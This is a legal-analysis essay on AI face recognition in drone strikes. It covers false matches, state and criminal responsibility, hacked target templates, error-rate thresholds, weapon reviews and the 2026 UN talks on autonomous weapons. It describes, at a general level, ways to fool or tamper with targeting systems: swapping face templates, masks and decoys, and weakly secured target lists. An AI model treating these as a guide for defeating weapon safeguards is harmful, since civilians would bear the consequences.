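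A face match can remove doubt about who a person is, but the legality of an attack does not always depend on identity. Soldiers may attack a farmer while he is planting a mine, whoever he is. Identity matters when an army believes that someone has a lasting fighting role in an armed group and may therefore be attacked at other times too. Rosenzweig and Pacholska warn that this kind of targeting can become punishment, with an army killing people for what they once did although they are no longer a threat. An outdated list of faces makes this easier because it may still include people who have stopped fighting.

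### A false match that kills a civilian

Suppose a drone searching for a bomb-maker gives a shopkeeper a similarity score of 0.41, just above the threshold of 0.4. An officer approves the match and the strike kills the shopkeeper. The army has attacked a civilian, but Rosenzweig and Pacholska describe the duty to verify targets as an obligation of means, not of result, so an officer who made the required effort has met it even if he is wrong.

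The same score can therefore precede a lawful strike or an unlawful one. In the earlier examples, about 99% of alerts were right in the best case, but only 8% were right when false matches were more common and the target was probably absent. An officer in the first situation who also compared the photographs himself can argue that his mistake was reasonable. An officer in the second situation attacked a person who was probably not the target. Not having been told the error rate would be a poor excuse if he could have asked for it, and so would having read a score of 0.99 as 99% certainty.

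Rosenzweig and Pacholska suggest that using a face recognition system that is not reliable enough could breach a duty of care. On that argument, a mistaken attack would be indiscriminate and would violate the victim's right to life. They add that a commander who doubts the target's identity may have to cancel the attack if the threat is not immediate and another chance is likely. When the target is one named person, another chance is often likely, so urgency will seldom justify a hasty identity check.

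The US military's investigations of two other mistaken strikes by its own forces show how differently the same rules can be applied. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Its targeting system had pointed to an empty field, so the crew picked a nearby building that resembled the description they had. The military concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of war but had not committed a war crime, because they did not know the building was a hospital. In August 2021 an American drone in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after analysts mistook an aid worker for a militant. A Pentagon review attributed the mistake to confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of law.

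The European Court of Human Rights took a stricter view in July 2025, when it held Russia responsible for the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. The court thought that the people who fired had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but it faulted Russia for taking no measures to ensure that targets were correctly identified. An army that never tested its face recognition in field conditions would be open to similar criticism.

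If the strike on the shopkeeper was unlawful, the state whose army carried it out is responsible and may owe his family compensation. Convicting an individual is much harder. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians, but the officer believed he was attacking a bomb-maker. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient, but not carelessness. Its standard might cover a commander who lowered the threshold knowing that most matches would then be wrong. A state can therefore be responsible for an unlawful strike even if nobody has committed a crime.

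### A false match that kills another lawful target

In the second case, the man who scored 0.41 is a fighter in the bomb-maker's group, so the army could lawfully have attacked him on purpose. Rosenzweig and Pacholska see no violation at first sight, because the law protects people according to their status and conduct, and the victim had no more protection than the drone's intended target.

They assume that the attack was not expected to harm anyone else. If it was, the mistake can matter a great deal. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A commander might accept the likely deaths of two neighbours to kill a chief bomb-maker, but not to kill a cook who sometimes stands guard. If the drone mistakes the cook for the bomb-maker, the neighbours die without the advantage that was meant to justify the attack. The commander's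 decision may still be lawful, because its lawfulness depends on what he reasonably expected, but only if he had good reason to trust the identification.

He may also have neglected his duty to verify and been lucky. The same drone, with the same threshold, could kill a shopkeeper the next day. An army that records the first strike as a success because the dead man was a fighter will not learn that its system picked the wrong person. The army also has a reason to decide afterwards that an unidentified dead man was a fighter, so investigators should ask what evidence of that existed before the strike.

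American policy is stricter here than the law of war. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people whom commanders or operators did not intend to target. Killing the cook would count as one, even though he was a lawful target.

### A strike redirected by a hacker

In the third case, an intruder replaces the bomb-maker's face template with a journalist's, and the drone kills the journalist. The intruder has used the army's weapon to attack a civilian. If he is taking part in the war, this clearly violates the law of war and is probably a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers people who commit a crime through someone else, even an innocent person, so the intruder could be guilty even though an officer on the other side gave the order.

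Whether a government is responsible for a hacker's attack depends on the hacker's relationship with it. A state is responsible for what its own soldiers and intelligence officers do. For private hackers, the International Court of Justice requires evidence that the state directed or controlled the operation itself. Sympathizing with the hackers or funding them is not enough. Such evidence is hard to get, particularly if the hackers worked through computers in several countries.

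The army whose drone fired may be responsible too. The officer who approved the strike made a reasonable mistake if the list looked genuine and he had no cause for suspicion. But the duty to take precautions also applies to the people who planned the operation, and an army can foresee that its enemy will try to tamper with a target list. If testers had reported that anyone who guessed a password could edit the list, and nobody fixed it, the army would struggle to argue that it had done everything feasible. This scenario is realistic, since the GAO found that one weapon's developers had corrected only one of 20 known weaknesses. No court has ruled on how much cybersecurity the duty requires, so the question is unsettled.

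The answer changes with the type of interference. These are inferences from the general rules.

| Interference | The army that owns the drone | The person who interfered |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over the drone and flies it into a civilian | Did not carry out the attack, but may have neglected security | Attacked a civilian |
| Swaps a face template, and an officer approves the strike | Carried out the attack, lawfully if the mistake was reasonable | Attacked a civilian through the officer |
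| Redirects the drone to one of the army's own soldiers | Lost a soldier to its own weapon | Probably acted lawfully if he is an enemy combatant |
| Hangs a poster of the wanted man on an empty building | Must still verify the target | Used a lawful decoy |
| Tricks a civilian into wearing a mask of the wanted man | Must still verify the target | Broke the law by exposing the civilian to attack |

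The last two rows differ because the law of war allows some tricks but not others. Additional Protocol I lists camouflage and decoys as lawful ruses, so a fighter may wear face paint or a sticker that stops a drone from recognising him. However, he may not protect himself by making the drone attack a civilian.

### Could the law set an acceptable error rate?

Neither the treaties nor the 2023 directive sets a numerical limit on acceptable error. A commander's doubt about the person in front of the camera depends on the share of alerts that are correct. Laboratories can measure the false match rate (FMR), which is an argument for setting a fixed maximum, but that maximum would not directly limit the commander's doubt.

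The earlier formula can be turned round to find the FMR a mission needs. Let q be the share of alerts that must be right, p the probability that the target is present, h the probability that the software recognises him if he is, and M the number of bystanders. For a drone searching for one man:

highest acceptable FMR = p × h × (1 − q) / (q × M)

The table uses h = 0.9 and assumes one comparison for each person.

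| Chance that the target is present | Bystanders | Highest FMR if 95% of alerts must be right | Highest FMR if 99% must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 in 210,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 10% | 200 | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 220,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1 in 2.1 million | 1 in 11 million |

The strictest value is about 2,600 times as strict as the loosest. A legal limit of one in a million would be much stricter than necessary in a small village where the man is known to live, but under the same limit, one alert in ten would still be wrong in a city market where he might be.

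A law could instead fix q, the share of alerts that must be right. That is closer to the legal question, but meeting the requirement depends on p, which comes from informants and analysts, and a commander who wants to attack can find reasons to raise it. Choosing q is also a moral decision. At 95%, an army that acts on 100 alerts should expect to kill the wrong person five times. It could not simply justify these deaths as incidental losses, as it might the deaths of people near a target, because it would have aimed at these people.

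A numerical limit on the false match rate would be more useful as a minimum standard for letting a weapon into service. A government could refuse any system that exceeded the limit in realistic conditions, and still require commanders to judge each attack. The main danger is that officers would treat certification as permission to stop checking targets themselves. Showing that the rate is below one in 11 million would also take about 33 million comparisons without a false match.

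### Reviews before a weapon enters service

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon or way of fighting would break international law in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The United States also reviews its weapons, although the article does not bind it.

Reviewers consider how an army expects to use a weapon. According to the official commentary on the protocol, quoted by Rosenzweig and Pacholska, a state need not foresee every possible misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. This is sensible for misuse by the owner, but reviewers should still consider hackers and disguises, because enemies will try to deceive a weapon during its normal use. A reviewer who assumes reliable camera images and an unaltered target list is not assessing the weapon under wartime conditions.

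A review can also become outdated when a new network or threshold changes the error rates. Article 36 covers weapons and methods, not the individual entries on a target list, which may change every day. An army might avoid a review by classing its face search as intelligence software, although analysts use it to choose whom to attack. Rosenzweig and Pacholska think the main legal risk of face recognition arises before anyone uses it, when armies collect and process personal data. They also think Article 36 is the only part of the law of war that applies to this stage.

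The Pentagon's 2023 directive is more specific. It requires realistic tests to show that a weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. For face recognition, these tests should include masks and printed patterns. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get input from an operator. Developers must make failures unlikely and limit their consequences, and must protect the system against tampering and cyberattack in proportion to the harm an intruder could do. They must retest the system after changing it.

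Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the review for an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, do not need this approval. The Pentagon could argue that a drone sent after one named man is semi-autonomous because a person chose him, but the operator chose a name and a photograph, and the software decides which person in the crowd they belong to. If the exemption applied, the drone would not need senior review in the situation where a false match is most dangerous, though it would still have to meet the requirements on testing and security.

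### Permit, restrict or prohibit

Rosenzweig and Pacholska argue that the law of war is neutral about technology and does not ban facial recognition as such, and that most military equipment can be used unlawfully. They criticise opponents for relying on extreme scenarios, such as a weapon that attacks on a face match alone, with no limit of time or place and no way to abort. They expect armies to use a match alongside other intelligence. They also do not think the right to privacy prevents the use of facial recognition in combat, because that right protects people only against arbitrary interference, and checking a target's identity serves a legal duty.

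Andersin partly agrees. She concludes that face recognition can make identification more accurate and help armies comply with the law, depending on where they use it. But she worries about combining it with decision-support systems such as Lavender, which process so much data that an inaccurate match can have unforeseen consequences. For example, a checkpoint camera might mistake a baker for a courier. The software then adds the baker's address and phone calls to the courier's file, and a commander receives a recommendation that seems to rest on several sources but depends on one false match. Relying on other intelligence, as Rosenzweig and Pacholska do, offers no protection here because that intelligence is not independent of the match. Andersin calls for commanders who understand the technology and have enough time to check its recommendations.

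The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would go much further. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents a person in some other way. A face template is a profile of one person, so the ban would cover a drone that attacks when it finds a match, but not software that reports the match to an officer who then decides whether to attack.

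The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously risk violating the law, including by killing people who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects them to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Rosenzweig and Pacholska answer that reliable recognition could reduce casualties, but this does not address surrender, which a face match cannot detect. The ICRC's case against fully automatic attacks is therefore stronger. However, its proposal would do little to protect the baker, who would be killed on an officer's order.

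### The UN talks after November 2026

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, the CCW's expert group adopted a report listing elements of a possible agreement. More than 70 states supported the group's work as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also judged the text sufficient to start negotiating, though it thought the report failed to reflect all the progress made.

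The review conference in November did not start negotiations on a binding protocol. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a proposal to negotiate one by 2028 had majority support early in the week but then lost one commitment after another. In the early hours of 21 November, Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would bind anyone. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reports that the parties could not agree on a mandate for a binding ban.

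Russia had said at a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, joined the September consensus but stated for the record that the text should not lead to a binding treaty or require anyone to share source code or training data. Any of these states can block a binding CCW protocol. Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW, as others did for the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. Russia and the United States have not joined either treaty.

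The drafts do not mention face recognition. The expert group's December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers systems that "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. Identifying a target in this sense can just mean recognising a tank. The draft also covers weapons whose operator has set the target's parameters, which seems to include a drone carrying one man's photograph.

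The September wording may be less clear on this point. It includes a sentence about a "specific group of targets". According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, the chair explained that the phrase means targets that the attacking personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, and does not exclude weapons that select targets within a category. A state could argue that a list of named people is a specific group and that a drone searching for them falls outside the definition. Critics could reply that the drone still selects which passer-by to attack. The same dispute exists over the American directive.

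The December 2025 draft called for legal reviews, realistic testing and measures against bias, but did not use the word "reliability". By July 2026, according to the ICRC, the draft required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, and its operation to be traceable and explainable. Some states objected that these were not agreed legal terms. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that the chair presented a revised paragraph on 3 September, and that Armenia still welcomed its safeguards on reliability and bias. Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and fundamental changes. In summarising the adopted report, the chair mentioned measures to reduce risk and to make a weapon's effects understandable, but did not name reliability.

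The provisions on cybersecurity are older and weaker. The December 2025 draft does not address the subject, except perhaps through its general call for testing. However, the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019, one of which is that states developing such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and false data. The principles are not binding, and they do not cover what a state should do if a hacked weapon kills someone.
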